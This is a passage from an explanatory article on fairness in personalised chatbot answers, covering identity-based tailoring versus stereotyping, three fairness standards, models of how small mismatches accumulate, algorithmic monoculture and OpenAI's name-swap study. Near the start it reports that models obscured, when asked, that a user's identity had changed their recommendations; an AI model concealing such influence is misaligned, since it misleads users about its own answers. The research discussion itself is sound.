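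The automated judge disagreed with people on 9% of the answers they checked. Many of the effects in the study are smaller than that, so only the large ones are convincing. Even those don't show that the suggestions were unwelcome. Pawar and colleagues acknowledge that someone called Takashi may be pleased to see sushi on a menu. Someone called Priya who eats roti every day would also be better off with an Indian meal plan than with the usual oatmeal. But another Priya may have grown up on oatmeal, and asking each of them what she normally eats would help both.

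Users can't rely on the assistant to tell them when their identity has affected its answer. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2025) found that a user's revealed identity significantly changed models' recommendations, but that the models obscured this when users asked. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues compared six kinds of cue and found that the effect also depends on how a user reveals their identity.

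### What models infer from conversation topics

*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) found little sign that models infer more about users from a conversation than from a name, even though a conversation contains more information. The study used about 34,500 conversations from two collections, whose participants had reported details such as their age, gender and ethnicity. Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese model, tried to guess seven of these characteristics from conversations in one collection. It did better than always choosing the largest group only for gender and English proficiency. On ethnicity it scored 68.4 out of 100, while always choosing the largest group would have scored 73.2.

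The researchers then added questions about salaries, state benefits, medicine, law and politics to the ends of the conversations and had three smaller models answer. Where recommended salaries differed significantly between groups, the largest gap averaged about $360 and never exceeded $571. Recommendations could differ by as much as $20,000 between individual conversations.

The topic of the earlier conversation was generally the best predictor of the advice. Models recommended higher salaries after a chat about luxury travel and lower ones after a chat about budgets or job hunting. For two users from the same group who had discussed the same topic, Gemma 3's recommendations differed by $1,494 on average. That gap grew by $14 when the users were from different groups and by $184 when they had discussed different topics.

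Conversation topics can still produce differences between groups. Younger users talked about job hunting more often, which helps explain why they received slightly lower salary recommendations. The model doesn't need to guess anyone's age for this to happen, because a topic that is more common in one group affects that group more and so acts as a proxy for it. The proxy is only partial, since accounting for topics reduced the statistical influence of users' characteristics by about 14%.

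This is a different problem from an identity-based assumption and probably needs a different remedy. The researchers told the models not to base advice on the user's characteristics, but this instruction helped only with political questions. That makes sense if the models were mostly reacting to the earlier topic. An assistant answering a salary question should ignore last week's holiday plans, regardless of the user's identity.

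The conversations came from paid participants, often began with a set opening message, and were unrelated to the final questions. Each test used only one conversation. An assistant that remembers months of someone's chats might infer much more about them.

### When identity is relevant

An assistant that ignored every mention of identity would fail people too. Goel and colleagues accept the evidence that stigma and discrimination cause additional stress for marginalised groups. They also point out that an attribution the post doesn't support may still be true. Someone who is afraid to bring up discrimination might be relieved when the assistant does. Wohn and colleagues note that people who say they are autistic usually expect this to affect the reply.

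Offering a resource is less risky than offering an explanation. An assistant can mention Trans Lifeline alongside a general crisis line without claiming to know why a trans user is distressed, and the user can ignore the suggestion. Similarly, it could tell immigrants that some counsellors work in other languages.

An assistant needs evidence from the user before attributing their distress to their identity. The best evidence is the user making the connection, as in "My manager mocks my accent and I dread going in." The assistant can then talk about discrimination directly. It can also discuss identity when the user asks about it, such as how to come out to their parents. Sometimes the circumstances make the connection likely, as when someone who can't sleep mentions that they are waiting for an asylum decision. Identity also sometimes changes the correct answer, whatever the user is feeling.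 For example, immigration status can determine which benefits a person may claim.

Neither a person's name nor the statement "I'm gay" is enough on its own to explain why they are sad. Callihoo and colleagues similarly propose that a disclosed identity should shape the reply only when it clearly relates to the user's concern.

If a connection is plausible but the user hasn't made it, asking is better than inferring, provided the answer would change what the assistant does next. "What do you think is behind this?" lets the woman with reduced hours talk about her visa, her rent or something else. "Is this because you're an immigrant?" contains the same assumption as the inference. Clinicians have a formal version of the open question in the Cultural Formulation Interview, which Goel and colleagues describe as a way to learn how patients understand their difficulties.

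If someone may be in immediate danger, questions about safety should come first. Otherwise, one open question is usually enough to start with. The assistant can ask a White teacher and a Black immigrant the same question, without first deciding whose identity is probably causing them trouble.

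## When a difference between answers is unfair

Two people ask an assistant how to get promoted. It advises one of them, "You should take the lead on visible projects." The other reads, "You might consider, if appropriate, taking on additional responsibilities." The example comes from Amiri-Margavi and colleagues. Suppose the requests were the same, except that the second person mentioned being an immigrant. Many people would call the difference unfair, and their reasoning probably goes like this:

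1. The two users have the same need.
2. Their answers differ because of a group that one of them belongs to.
3. The difference leaves that user worse served.
4. Nothing the user said or wanted justifies the difference.
5. The difference is therefore unfair.

A critic can challenge each of the four premises.

People need different things. An immigrant, for example, may need a promotion that keeps a work visa valid. The principle that like cases deserve like treatment doesn't settle which differences between answers are unfair, because it doesn't specify which cases are alike. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2025) traces the principle to Plato and Aristotle and notes that it gives little support to critics of social inequality. Someone who believed that slaves were inferior by nature could accept the principle and still defend slavery.

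*Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* distinguishes morally decisive factors, such as needs, rights or merit, which can justify different outcomes, from morally arbitrary ones, which can't. Two users only have to be alike in the decisive factors for a difference between their answers to be unfair. If they ask for advice on getting promoted, those factors include their job, experience and goals. Immigration status is arbitrary here, but it would be decisive if they had asked about visas.

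"Because of a group" is also hard to define. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) argues that before asking how a system would have treated someone if they were of another race, we have to choose which imaginary world to compare with ours. A person born into another group might have gone to a different school, had a different accent and job, and sent the AI a different message.

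But a chat assistant responds only to text, so a paired test can reveal whether the words "I'm an immigrant" changed the answer. The test measures the effect of those words rather than the effect of being an immigrant, but that is enough to support the premise when the words state the user's group directly. A name is weaker evidence because it may also suggest the user's age or social class.

Different advice isn't always worse. Cautious career advice might suit someone whose manager dislikes self-promotion, so calling the difference unfair requires evidence that the user lost something. Asking users whether they are satisfied provides only part of that evidence, because someone who has only ever received timid advice may be content with it and still miss a promotion. In *What Is the Point of Equality?* (1999), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson objects to theories that let private contentment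 make up for public injustice. If people manage to be happy despite oppression, she writes, this "hardly justifies continuing the oppression".

The fourth premise is too narrow, because the correct answer can depend on a user's group even if the user didn't ask for different treatment. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the American military draft, which applies to men but not women. A man and a woman who ask whether it applies to them should get different answers. The premise should also require that no fact about the user's situation justifies the difference. A guess based on what is common in the group isn't such a fact. For example, it doesn't explain why a particular immigrant can't sleep.

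### When everyone gets the same answer

Even with these repairs, the argument doesn't cover cases where people receive the same answer. For example, it gives no reason to object to the oatmeal plan, because both patients with diabetes received it.

In 2024, Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 sets of test questions for language models and found that 32 rewarded models for treating all groups alike. They wrote 16,000 multiple-choice questions to test whether models can tell when groups should be treated differently. Half of these require the model to distinguish between groups. In one, the model must choose which headwear a shop with a no-headwear rule may refuse to allow at a job interview. The correct answer is a baseball cap and not a hijab, because American employers must make reasonable allowance for religious practice. In the other half, the correct answer treats the groups the same.

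Wang and colleagues use two scores:

*difference awareness = correct distinctions / questions that require one*

*contextual awareness = correct distinctions / (correct distinctions + needless distinctions)*

Suppose a model draws the correct distinction in 600 of the 1,000 questions that require one, and draws a needless distinction in 400 of the 1,000 that don't. Both of its scores are 0.6. A model that never distinguishes between groups scores 0 for difference awareness, although it could do very well on most of the older tests.

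Later models still have difficulty with such questions. In *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) suspect that models can recognise relevant differences but use equal treatment as a shortcut. They had ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, decide whether group membership should matter before answering. This method gave the highest difference awareness of the five compared in 28 of 40 combinations of model and test.

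That score would also rise if the method only made models more likely to distinguish between groups, so a higher score doesn't prove better judgement. When the researchers corrected a model's first decision, its final answer sometimes didn't improve or got worse. The four tests they used depend on contested value judgements, such as whether employers should make a special effort to recruit Black management analysts.

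Developers of chat assistants therefore have to choose between giving everyone the same answer, which favours the default user, and tailoring answers, which requires guessing who is asking, and the guess may be a stereotype. Lucy, Blodgett and colleagues (2023), in *"One-Size-Fits-All"?*, call these policies invariance and adaptation. They asked 491 people in the United States about automatic reply suggestions for messages that varied in names, countries, dialect or style, and found support for both. One person wanted adaptation because there is "no one-size-fits-all", while another wrote "DON'T ASSUME ANYTHING".

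In *Alignment by Stereotyping*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the risk of tailoring. They gave seven models short profiles of 1,000 real World Values Survey participants, with details such as age, education, occupation and continent, and compared each model's answers to 55 survey questions with the person's own. The profiles raised the average correlation between GPT-5.1's answers and the participants' own from 0.584 to 0.613. But for 80.8% of people, the model's answers were closer to the typical answers of their demographic group than their own answers were. The figure was about 50% when the researchers replaced the model's answers with those of another real member of the group.

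Part of the high figure is unavoidable because a profile contains so little information. Someone who knows only a stranger's age, job and continent can do little better than guess what such people usually think, and a good guess will be closer to the middle of the group than most of its members are.

Zhong and colleagues also replaced the profile with an invented conversation that gradually revealed details about the person. GPT-5.1's answers became less typical of the group but no more like the individual's. The share fell from 80.8% to 32.4%, but the correlation also fell, to 0.54 or 0.57 depending on the topic, both lower than when the model had no information about the person.

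An assistant can partly escape the dilemma by tailoring its answer to what users say about their needs. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of how personalisation affects people over time, instructed a chatbot to use only details "clearly relevant to the user's current query". In its example, a recent maths graduate and practising Buddhist asks for career advice, and the degree matters more than the religion. But the same instructions also told the chatbot that very few responses should be generic, which encourages it to use details it could have left out.

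This approach doesn't help people who have said nothing about themselves, since they still get a default answer. Users also can't easily check it. Raman and colleagues want companies to disclose how their systems personalise answers, partly so that people can distinguish personalisation from stereotyping.

### Three standards of fairness

The simplest standard is identical treatment, which requires a system to produce the same output whatever group a person belongs to. Hiding the group from the system isn't enough. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) shows why with an example about car insurance. Suppose aggressive drivers tend to buy red cars, so an insurer charges more to cover red cars. Members of one race also tend to buy red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. They pay more than they should, even though the insurer never asks about race.

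Kusner and colleagues propose a stricter test. A system is counterfactually fair if, for every possible output *y* and every other group *a′*,

*P(Ŷ<sub>A←a</sub>(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ<sub>A←a′</sub>(U) = y | X = x, A = a)*

Here *Ŷ* is the system's output, *A* is the person's group, *X* is everything else the system can observe about them, and *U* stands for background factors that the group doesn't influence. The arrow means imagining a change to the person's group and everything that depends on it. Each output must be just as likely as it would have been if the same person had belonged to another group. The insurer fails this test because in another group the driver might have bought a blue car and paid less.

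The oatmeal plan passes the test if both patients would have received it whatever their background. A better answer may fail. Suppose one patient says she eats roti, which she does because of where her family comes from. With another background she would have mentioned a different food and received a different plan, so her answer depends on her group. Kusner and colleagues mention variants of the test that allow some of these effects, but someone still has to decide which ones are acceptable. They developed the test for predictions about people, such as how likely someone is to have an accident or succeed in law school. When people ask for advice, the same output can help one person much more than another.

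Equal benefit is a standard that compares those benefits directly. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* defines a version of it, fair equality of chances, as

*F(b | s, d) = F(b | s′, d)*

where *F* is the distribution of the benefit *b*, *s* and *s′* are any two groups, and *d* represents the decisive factors, such as need. People with the same need should have the same prospects of benefiting, whichever group they belong to. The oatmeal plan fails because the patient who eats roti gets less out of it. A plan based on roti would help her as much as oatmeal helps the other patient.

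One problem is that a developer could also equalise the benefit by making the oatmeal plan worse. Anderson notes that many egalitarians avoid this by allowing inequalities that don't harm the people who are worst off. She also discusses expensive tastes. If benefit means satisfaction, a user who is satisfied only by a forty-page illustrated menu has a claim to far more help than someone who is easily pleased. It is therefore better to measure whether each patient can follow the diet than how satisfied they are with the plan.

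Anderson's own standard is equal standing. She thinks equality is mainly about how people relate to each other, and only secondarily about how much each person gets. When equals discuss something, everyone may take part, others listen respectfully and respond to their arguments, and nobody has to "bow and scrape" to get a hearing.

To show what a fair distribution can leave out, Anderson imagines a government that compensates people for bad luck and encloses a letter with each cheque. It tells disabled people that their lives are less worth living than other people's, and tells the "stupid and untalented" that they have little to offer. Even if the amounts were right, the letters would be insulting. Leaving them out wouldn't solve the problem, in Anderson's view, because the government would still be paying people because it considered them inferior. She concludes that "only pity is condescending",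 since compassion responds to suffering without comparing the sufferer to anyone.

By this standard, a single oatmeal plan is a minor matter. The problem becomes more serious if people who eat roti always have to present themselves as exceptions and people who eat oatmeal never do. *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (2021) draws on the same tradition to argue that researchers should look beyond isolated decisions to social relationships and institutions. A plan based on roti could also fail the standard if its wording were condescending.

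Equal standing can apply between a user and the company that designed a chatbot, or among the people who use it, so it doesn't depend on whether the chatbot can respect or pity anyone. *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity* (2025) argues that current chatbots lack beliefs, desires and moral capacities, and that people offend their own dignity when they treat one as an equal. Anderson's argument covers institutions as well as individuals, and she includes the internet among the places where citizens should be able to take part as equals. *It's Not Fairness, and It's Not Fair* (2022) applies her theory to hiring algorithms, which don't have attitudes either.

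Identical treatment is the easiest of the three standards to test, and a failed test is a useful warning because an unexpected difference between answers needs an explanation. Equal benefit is a better goal for an assistant that gives advice, but developers shouldn't pursue it in ways that treat some users as inferior. Preventing that requires the third standard, equal standing, which is the hardest to measure.

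### Four hard cases

In each of the four cases below, an assistant changes its answer because of a user's apparent group. Strict identical treatment forbids all four changes, but the results vary under the other two standards.

**A story whose hero shares the user's gender.** Ashley asks for an adventure story and gets a heroine, while Anthony gets a hero. If the stories are equally good, neither user is worse served, so the third premise of the argument is false and the difference isn't unfair. It would be unfair if the heroines usually waited to be rescued while the heroes rescued others, because the stories would then give one gender a lower standing. Some people object to the assistant guessing gender at all. In Lucy and colleagues' study of names, 39.3% of participants thought a system should never infer gender from a name. An assistant can easily avoid guessing by varying the hero's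 gender for all users.

**A halal recipe offered because of a surname.** A user called Rahman asks for a chicken recipe, and the assistant offers a "halal chicken dinner". On average, this guess might well help people with that surname, because a non-Muslim loses very little by getting a halal recipe, while an observant Muslim couldn't use a recipe with wine. But the guess also assigns the user a religion, and it would be less helpful to a user who wanted coq au vin.

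The assistant could offer a recipe without wine and not mention religion, or ask every user about dietary restrictions. A participant in Lucy and colleagues' study did something similar when editing a suggested reply to a visitor from Afghanistan who wanted to schedule a meeting. The reply proposed a bar, and the participant changed this to a "nearby place" because it was "better not to assume someone is a drinker". The new reply is suitable whether or not the visitor drinks.

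**Simpler wording for a non-native speaker.** Simpler wording is justified if the user asks for simple English, but not just because they come from another country. Another participant replaced "Sure, sounds cool" in a reply to someone from Eritrea, in case a non-native speaker didn't understand "cool". But the Eritrean had written in fluent, informal English.

The hardest case is a message that suggests the user is struggling with English. Shorter sentences and common words may help more here, but difficulty with English isn't evidence of difficulty with the subject. A cardiologist writing in her third language may want plain grammar and still need all the medical detail. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* allows language proficiency to affect access to some services, provided it doesn't create barriers to essential functions. An AI can therefore use simpler wording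 to explain a medicine, but it shouldn't leave out a side effect to keep the answer short.

Suppose 70% of one group and 30% of another prefer formal answers, and everyone else prefers informal ones. An assistant that is always informal suits 30% of the first group and 70% of the second. If it is formal with the first group and informal with the second, it suits 70% of both. The groups now benefit equally, but 30% of the people in each still get the tone they don't prefer, now because the assistant generalised about their group. The formula for equal benefit doesn't detect this because it only compares groups.

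The user's message is often a better guide. Lucy and colleagues found that participants rejected informal replies in 28.6% of cases when the original message was less casual, and in 9.5% when it was more casual. But matching the user's style can also go wrong. The 41 participants who used features such as stretched words or extra punctuation in their writing were less likely than other participants to want replies that always adapted to them.

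*Mind the Style* (2026), a study of how people respond to chatbots' communication styles, recommends basing style on users' preferences instead of their demographics and letting users change it. People in either group can use a tone setting, or a request such as "Please be more formal", to get the style they like without the assistant knowing their group.

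## How small mismatches add up

Most of the mismatches described so far are small. Converting toast into roti takes a few minutes, and someone who gets oddly timid career advice may have forgotten it by lunchtime. Mismatches become more serious if they keep happening to the same people, which can do damage in four ways:

1. The costs add up, one answer at a time.
2. People reach a threshold at which they stop using the assistant.
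3. A task has many steps, and a fault in any one of them spoils the result.
4. People try another assistant and find the same fault there.

Each of these needs its own evidence, because someone who loses six hours a year to small corrections has a different problem from someone who gave up on the assistant in the first week.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented. Groups A and B use the same assistant, and everyone asks it five questions a day. Its answers are equally accurate for both groups, but 10% of them contain a mismatch for people in group A and 15% for people in group B. Over a year, the difference is

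*365 × 5 × (0.15 − 0.10) ≈ 91*

so each person in group B meets about 91 more mismatches on average. If each takes four minutes to fix, the extra adaptation work comes to about six hours a year. That is annoying but hardly ruinous, and it grows at a steady rate.

A threshold can turn the same five-point difference into a much larger one. Suppose people stop using the assistant if they meet at least three mismatches in their first 20 answers, which is four days of use. If *p* is the chance of a mismatch in each answer, the share who quit is

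*P(quit) = 1 − (1 − p)²⁰ − 20p(1 − p)¹⁹ − 190p²(1 − p)¹⁸*

where the three subtracted terms are the chances of meeting no mismatches, one and two. About 32% of group A and 60% of group B quit. The gap depends heavily on how patient people are.

| Mismatches in 20 answers that make someone quit | Group A: share who quit | Group B: share who quit |
|---|---|---|
| One | 88% | 96% |
| Three | 32% | 60% |
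| Five | 4% | 17% |

If one mismatch is enough to make someone leave, nearly everyone in both groups leaves, and if it takes five, most people stay. The groups differ most when the threshold is somewhere in between.

Suppose someone uses the assistant for a task with ten steps, such as registering a small business, and every step has to work. Most mismatches wouldn't spoil a step, so assume each step succeeds 98% of the time for group A and 95% for group B. The chance of completing the whole task is then 82% for group A (0.98¹⁰) and 60% for group B (0.95¹⁰).

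These success rates assume that group B's mismatches are both more common and more likely to spoil a step. A third of them do so (5% out of 15%), compared with a fifth of group A's (2% out of 10%). If a fifth of mismatches spoiled a step in both groups, group B would complete the task 74% of the time, and the gap would be 8 percentage points instead of 22.

A dissatisfied user can also ask a different assistant. Suppose someone in group B asks three assistants the same question, and each gives mismatched answers 15% of the time. If their faults are unrelated, all three answers will be mismatched in only about 0.3% of cases (0.15³). If the assistants share exactly the same faults, the figure stays at 15%, so asking the other two doesn't help.

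### When mismatches cluster

The figures for quitting and for the ten-step task assume that one mismatch doesn't make another more or less likely. But real mismatches probably cluster. Someone with an uncommon diet may get a mismatched answer every time they ask about food, while their neighbour never does.

Clustering doesn't change the average of 91 extra mismatches a year, but it can change how many people quit. In the extreme case, 15% of group B get a mismatch in every answer and the rest never get one. Then only 15% of group B and, by the same reasoning, 10% of group A quit after three mismatches. The gap between the groups shrinks from 27 percentage points to five, although the people who quit have a much worse experience.

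Clustering can have the opposite effect when users are patient. Suppose half of group B have a mismatch rate of 5% and the other half a rate of 25%. About 29% of the group would then reach five mismatches in 20 answers, compared with 17% if everyone's rate were 15%.

The ten-step task also looks less alarming if the same people fail at each step. An assistant that assumes the wrong country at the start may get the form, the fee and the deadline wrong for one person and get everything right for another. If 5% of group B fail at every step and the rest never fail, 95% complete the task. The true figure would probably be between 60% and 95%, so much of the apparent damage may come from assuming that failures at different steps are independent.

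### Micro-inequities and microaggressions

The idea that small slights accumulate long predates chatbots. In 1973 the economist Mary Rowe took a job at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology finding out how the workplace could improve for underrepresented people. In *Micro-affirmations & Micro-inequities*, Rowe (2008) recalls that she expected to find big problems and did find some, such as a pension plan that paid men and women differently for the same service. But she also noticed names missing from lists, people introduced as someone else of the same race, and invitations for staff to bring their wives.

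Rowe called these micro-inequities and defined them as "apparently small events which are often ephemeral and hard-to-prove". In Rowe's definition, they are often unintentional and occur wherever people are seen as different. According to *Micro-inequities, Micro-agressions, and Micro-affirmations*, a page in MIT's online archive, the term extended the psychiatrist Chester Pierce's 1970 work on racist microaggressions. Mismatches in AI answers fit the definition fairly well, because nobody intends them and a single one, such as a meal plan that includes toast, doesn't prove that a community is served less well.

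Rowe concluded that micro-inequities had a "cumulative, corrosive effect" and had been a principal support for discrimination in the United States. She based this on years of watching an institution, not on measurements, and writes that she mainly "pondered" why little things would make a difference, if they did. She also wondered how anyone from an underrepresented group ever succeeded, and attributed it partly to talent and hard work and partly to what she called micro-affirmations, such as listening well and giving people credit. A count of slights therefore can't predict how someone's career will go.

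Psychologists disagree about how strong the evidence on microaggressions is. In *Microaggressions: Strong Claims, Inadequate Evidence* (2017), Scott Lilienfeld accepted that subtle slights occur but argued that the concept was too vague to study rigorously. He found little evidence that most members of minority groups take offence at such slights, or that the slights reveal hidden prejudice or damage mental health. Many studies relied on people's own reports of both slights and distress, and someone prone to negative emotions may report more of each. Lilienfeld recommended a moratorium on microaggression training until the research improved.

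Monnica Williams replied in *Microaggressions: Clarification, Evidence, and Impact* (2020) that the concept is clear enough to study. She cited research in which people who were more likely to commit microaggressions also held more prejudiced attitudes. She also cited evidence that microaggressions were still linked to psychological symptoms after researchers accounted for negative emotionality, which weakens Lilienfeld's alternative explanation. But a correlation at one point in time can't show that slights build up. To show that, researchers would need to measure the same people repeatedly.

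Some of this dispute doesn't apply to chatbots. Researchers can look for mismatches in an assistant's answers without relying on users' memories or deciding whether the assistant is prejudiced. But they still have to show that small events cause lasting harm.

### A simulated company

The best-known numbers come from a two-page article by Richard Martell, David Lane and Cynthia Emrich in 1996. They simulated a company with eight levels, starting with equal numbers of men and women at the bottom. Ratings determined who moved up, and the simulation slightly favoured men. By the time new employees had replaced all the original ones, 65% of the people at the top were men. Simpson (2010), in *Accumulation of Advantage and Disadvantage*, uses the result to illustrate the psychologist Virginia Valian's remark that "mountains are molehills piled one on top of the other".

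Second-hand accounts often make the bias sound smaller than it was. Simpson describes it as 1% in favour of promoting men, and *Why so Few, Still?*, a review of the obstacles facing women of colour in academia, describes it as a 1% downgrade to women's evaluations. The 1% was actually the share of the variance in ratings that gender explained. If *r*² is that share and there are equal numbers of men and women, the gap between their average ratings, in standard deviations, is

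*d = 2r / √(1 − r²) = 0.2 / √0.99 ≈ 0.20*

A bias of a fifth of a standard deviation is modest but not negligible. If ratings follow a bell curve and a company promotes the top tenth of a large pool, a bias of this size means that about 59% of the employees promoted in a single round will be men.

The number of rounds matters too. In *Simulating Gender Stratification*, Robison-Cox, Martell and Emrich (2007) compared simulated companies ranging from 757 managers on five levels to 27,531 on seven. Women tended to keep a larger share of the upper levels in smaller companies, partly because they faced fewer competitions on the way up. But even a 5% bias, on its own, left women's share of the upper levels above the researchers' target of 17%. When they added a larger obstacle, a division between line management and support jobs, only 5% of the large company's chief executives were women.

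Meldgin, Mitchell and Oswald (2024) replicated the 1996 simulation in *Modeling Gender Differences in the Job Promotion Process* and found that its result needed decades of typical promotion cycles, a constant gap in average ratings, and a low, random rate of departures. The bias had less effect when more people left, or when leaving depended more on performance. In many cases, a difference in how widely men's and women's ratings varied had more effect over time than a difference in their averages.

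Each step on a promotion ladder depends on the one before, but a mismatched answer from a chat assistant affects later use only if the user quits or a later question builds on that answer. The simulation is therefore a reasonable analogy for a long task in which every step has to work, but a poor one for everyday questions about dinner or email.

For someone who uses an assistant to learn a subject or build a business, a model of growth may be closer. Shandera, Matsick and colleagues (2021), in *RASE*, modelled academic careers as a cycle in which resources produce achievements, achievements earn status, and status brings new resources. Leaving aside random events, resources grow by 8% every six months for the first eight years. Suppose one group received 10% less status for the same achievements. Its growth rate would fall to 7.2%, and after 16 half-years its resources would be

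*1.072¹⁶ / 1.08¹⁶ ≈ 0.89*

times those of the other group. An 11% gap after eight years is real but not dramatic. The gap in status would be about 20%, because the group would have fewer achievements and get less credit for each one. This could matter a great deal wherever status has to pass a threshold, and Shandera and colleagues treat an invitation to speak at a prestigious institution as a sign that someone has passed one. They built the model to illustrate what could happen, and note that few studies have followed real careers in enough detail to calibrate it.

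### The same fault in every system

Switching to another assistant helps only if it has different faults. Researchers have studied a similar problem called algorithmic monoculture, in which many organisations make decisions with the same algorithm. Most of this work is about hiring. According to *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023), more than 60% of Fortune 100 companies and eight of the ten largest American federal agencies used the same résumé-screening service.

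*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows mathematically that a shared algorithm can make decisions worse overall even if it is more accurate for any one organisation using it alone. Intuitively, if one employer overlooks a good candidate, another with a different method may notice her, but one with the same algorithm will probably repeat the mistake.

In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Rishi Bommasani, Kathleen Creel and colleagues use the term outcome homogenisation for a pattern in which the same people repeatedly get errors or rejections. *Algorithmic Pluralism* cites an argument by Creel and Deborah Hellman that systematically excluding people can be unfair even when overall accuracy is high. In one alleged case, one employer after another rejected Kyle Behm. He eventually learned that they all used the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently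 marked him down because of a mental health condition.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, retell Behm's story but think critics have exaggerated the danger. They point out that if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people end up without one whether or not employers share an algorithm. Suppose there are three candidates and two employers who each hire one person, and we know nothing about how the algorithms rank people. With a shared algorithm, any given candidate is left out in two of the six possible rankings. With separate algorithms, the candidate is left out in 12 of the 36 possible pairs of rankings, so the chance is one third either way.

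A shared algorithm also isn't always more likely than varied ones to exclude an entire social group. If it is extremely biased against one group, it may exclude everyone in that group. But if it has no such bias, varied algorithms could exclude a group by chance when the shared one would not. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to detect and remove when a single algorithm determines the outcome.

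Hedden and Raghavan's main argument depends on jobs being scarce, but good answers are not scarce. An assistant can give one user a suitable meal plan without depriving anyone else. Hedden and Raghavan accept that varied algorithms would get more people hired if every employer took anyone above a fixed score, because there would then be more jobs. Asking several chatbots is more like that case. More people can find an answer that suits them if the chatbots have different faults, because chatbots with the same faults would all give the same people unsuitable answers.

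Current assistants seem to share some faults. Mor-Lan and colleagues found an American default across many models, and the ten models Pothugunta and Lalor tested agreed with each other more than people in the same country did. Neither result shows how often a user who gets a mismatched answer from one assistant would also get one from another assistant. Researchers could measure this fairly easily by sending the same questions to several assistants.

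### Do the losses last, and do they matter?

People adapt to these mismatches. A user in Kisumu may learn to mention mobile money in every request, or may need to mention it only once if the assistant has a memory. If everyone in group B learned enough in the first month to bring their mismatch rate down to 10%, they would meet about eight extra mismatches in total, instead of 91 every year. In the ten-step task, noticing and repairing half of the failures would raise group B's success rate from 60% to 78%.

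People can adapt, which is a good reason not to multiply one day's mismatches by 365. But adapting takes effort, each new subject can bring new mismatches, and people who quit after four days never get the chance to learn.

Other advantages can also offset these losses. In the Argentine experiment by Cruces and colleagues, people with less education gained more from the same assistant. If an assistant saved group B one more hour a week than group A, the extra time saved would be more than eight times the six hours lost to extra corrections. Rowe's micro-affirmations suggest a similar possibility for tone, since users may more easily overlook an occasional clumsy reply from an assistant that is usually patient and encouraging.

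Mekky and colleagues take a related view, weighting bias by how much harm it does. They give general-purpose chatbots the lowest weight, partly because users typically have other sources of information. They give twice that weight to education, recommendation and translation, because bias there can create cumulative disadvantage or reinforce stereotypes. They acknowledge that the weights are a matter of judgement. The categories also overlap, since people study and translate with general-purpose chatbots too, and other sources protect users less if they have the same faults.

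An average gain can also hide individual losses, since the people who save an hour a week may not be the ones who quit. If Anderson is right about equal standing, no amount of saved time makes it acceptable to talk down to someone.

Some philosophers deny that trivial harms can add up to a serious one. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon imagines a television station worker, Jones, trapped under equipment and suffering painful electric shocks. Rescuing him at once would interrupt a football match that millions are watching. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him no matter how many people are watching, because none of them would lose anything comparable. By the same reasoning, a million people who each spend four minutes fixing a recipe don't together suffer a harm as serious as that of one person who gets dangerous insulin advice.

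Scanlon's example is about small losses to many different people, so it doesn't show that small losses to one person can't add up. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagines a thousand torturers who each increase a victim's pain by an amount too small to notice. The victim ends up in agony.

Mismatches differ from Parfit's case because they are spread out over time, and annoyance fades. Suppose half of a person's annoyance disappears each day. If someone meets *m* mismatches a day, their annoyance settles at

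*m / (1 − 0.5) = 2m*

measured in fresh mismatches. Group A meets 0.5 a day and group B 0.75, so their levels settle at 1.0 and 1.5 within a couple of weeks and stay there. Annoyance would then never build up, however long people used the assistant. It could build up if repeated slights made people more sensitive to the next one, but that is a question for psychologists and can't be settled by arithmetic.

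Lost time doesn't fade in this way, although six hours a year is still a small loss. The objection is weakest when people quit or fail at a task. Someone who gives up on a useful assistant or fails to register a business may have suffered a serious loss, even if each mismatch that led to it was trivial.

### What happens to users over months

No published study seems to have followed chatbot users from different communities for months and counted the mismatches they encountered. The argument that small mismatches add up therefore rests on models and analogies rather than direct observation. OpenAI's warning that even rare patterns "could be harmful in the aggregate" was a reason to measure them, not a finding.

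The closest evidence comes from Liang and Wassink's survey of dialect speakers, in which about half stopped using a voice system when it failed. But those were outright failures rather than small mismatches, and a one-off survey can't show how many failures it took before people gave up.

Companies already hold records of millions of conversations, but records of current users could be misleading because the people who saw the most mismatches may have left. In the invented example, a company that checked the first 20 answers of only the people who stayed, those who saw fewer than three mismatches in that time, would find mismatches in about 6% of group A's answers and 7% of group B's. The true rates were 10% and 15%. To avoid this error, researchers would have to recruit people before they start using an assistant and keep in touch with those who stop.

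## Testing the same question with different users

A paired test is easier to run than a study that follows users for months. OpenAI ran the first large paired test based on real chats, in which Eloundou and colleagues replayed ChatGPT users' questions with different names attached.

At the time, ChatGPT had access to the user's name in about 15% of chats. The name came from Memory, which stores facts from earlier conversations, or from Custom Instructions, a profile that users write. The researchers could therefore swap Ashley for Anthony without changing the question. They used only the first message of each chat, because a different first answer might have changed what the user wrote next.

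The prompts came from ChatGPT Plus subscribers who wrote in English between late 2023 and early January 2024. A language model checked about 11.4 million of them against a list of 66 common tasks, such as debugging code, writing a cover letter or identifying medical symptoms, and about 30% matched one. Eloundou and colleagues kept 1.1 million prompts, including 100,000 drawn at random from all chats. They removed the few that revealed the user's name, gender or race, because a prompt that begins "As a single mother" would conflict with a name like Anthony.

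For gender, they used the 15 most common female and 15 most common male names in American birth records since 1960. For race, they used 320 names typical of Asian, Black, Hispanic and White men and women. They tested six models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to o1-preview, all now old.

### Three measures

GPT-4o scored the answers on all three measures. For quality, it rated them from 1 to 5 on nine criteria, including accuracy, completeness, clarity and tone. These ratings can show whether people with certain names get worse answers, but not how well an answer suits its reader, because GPT-4o had no information about who had asked.

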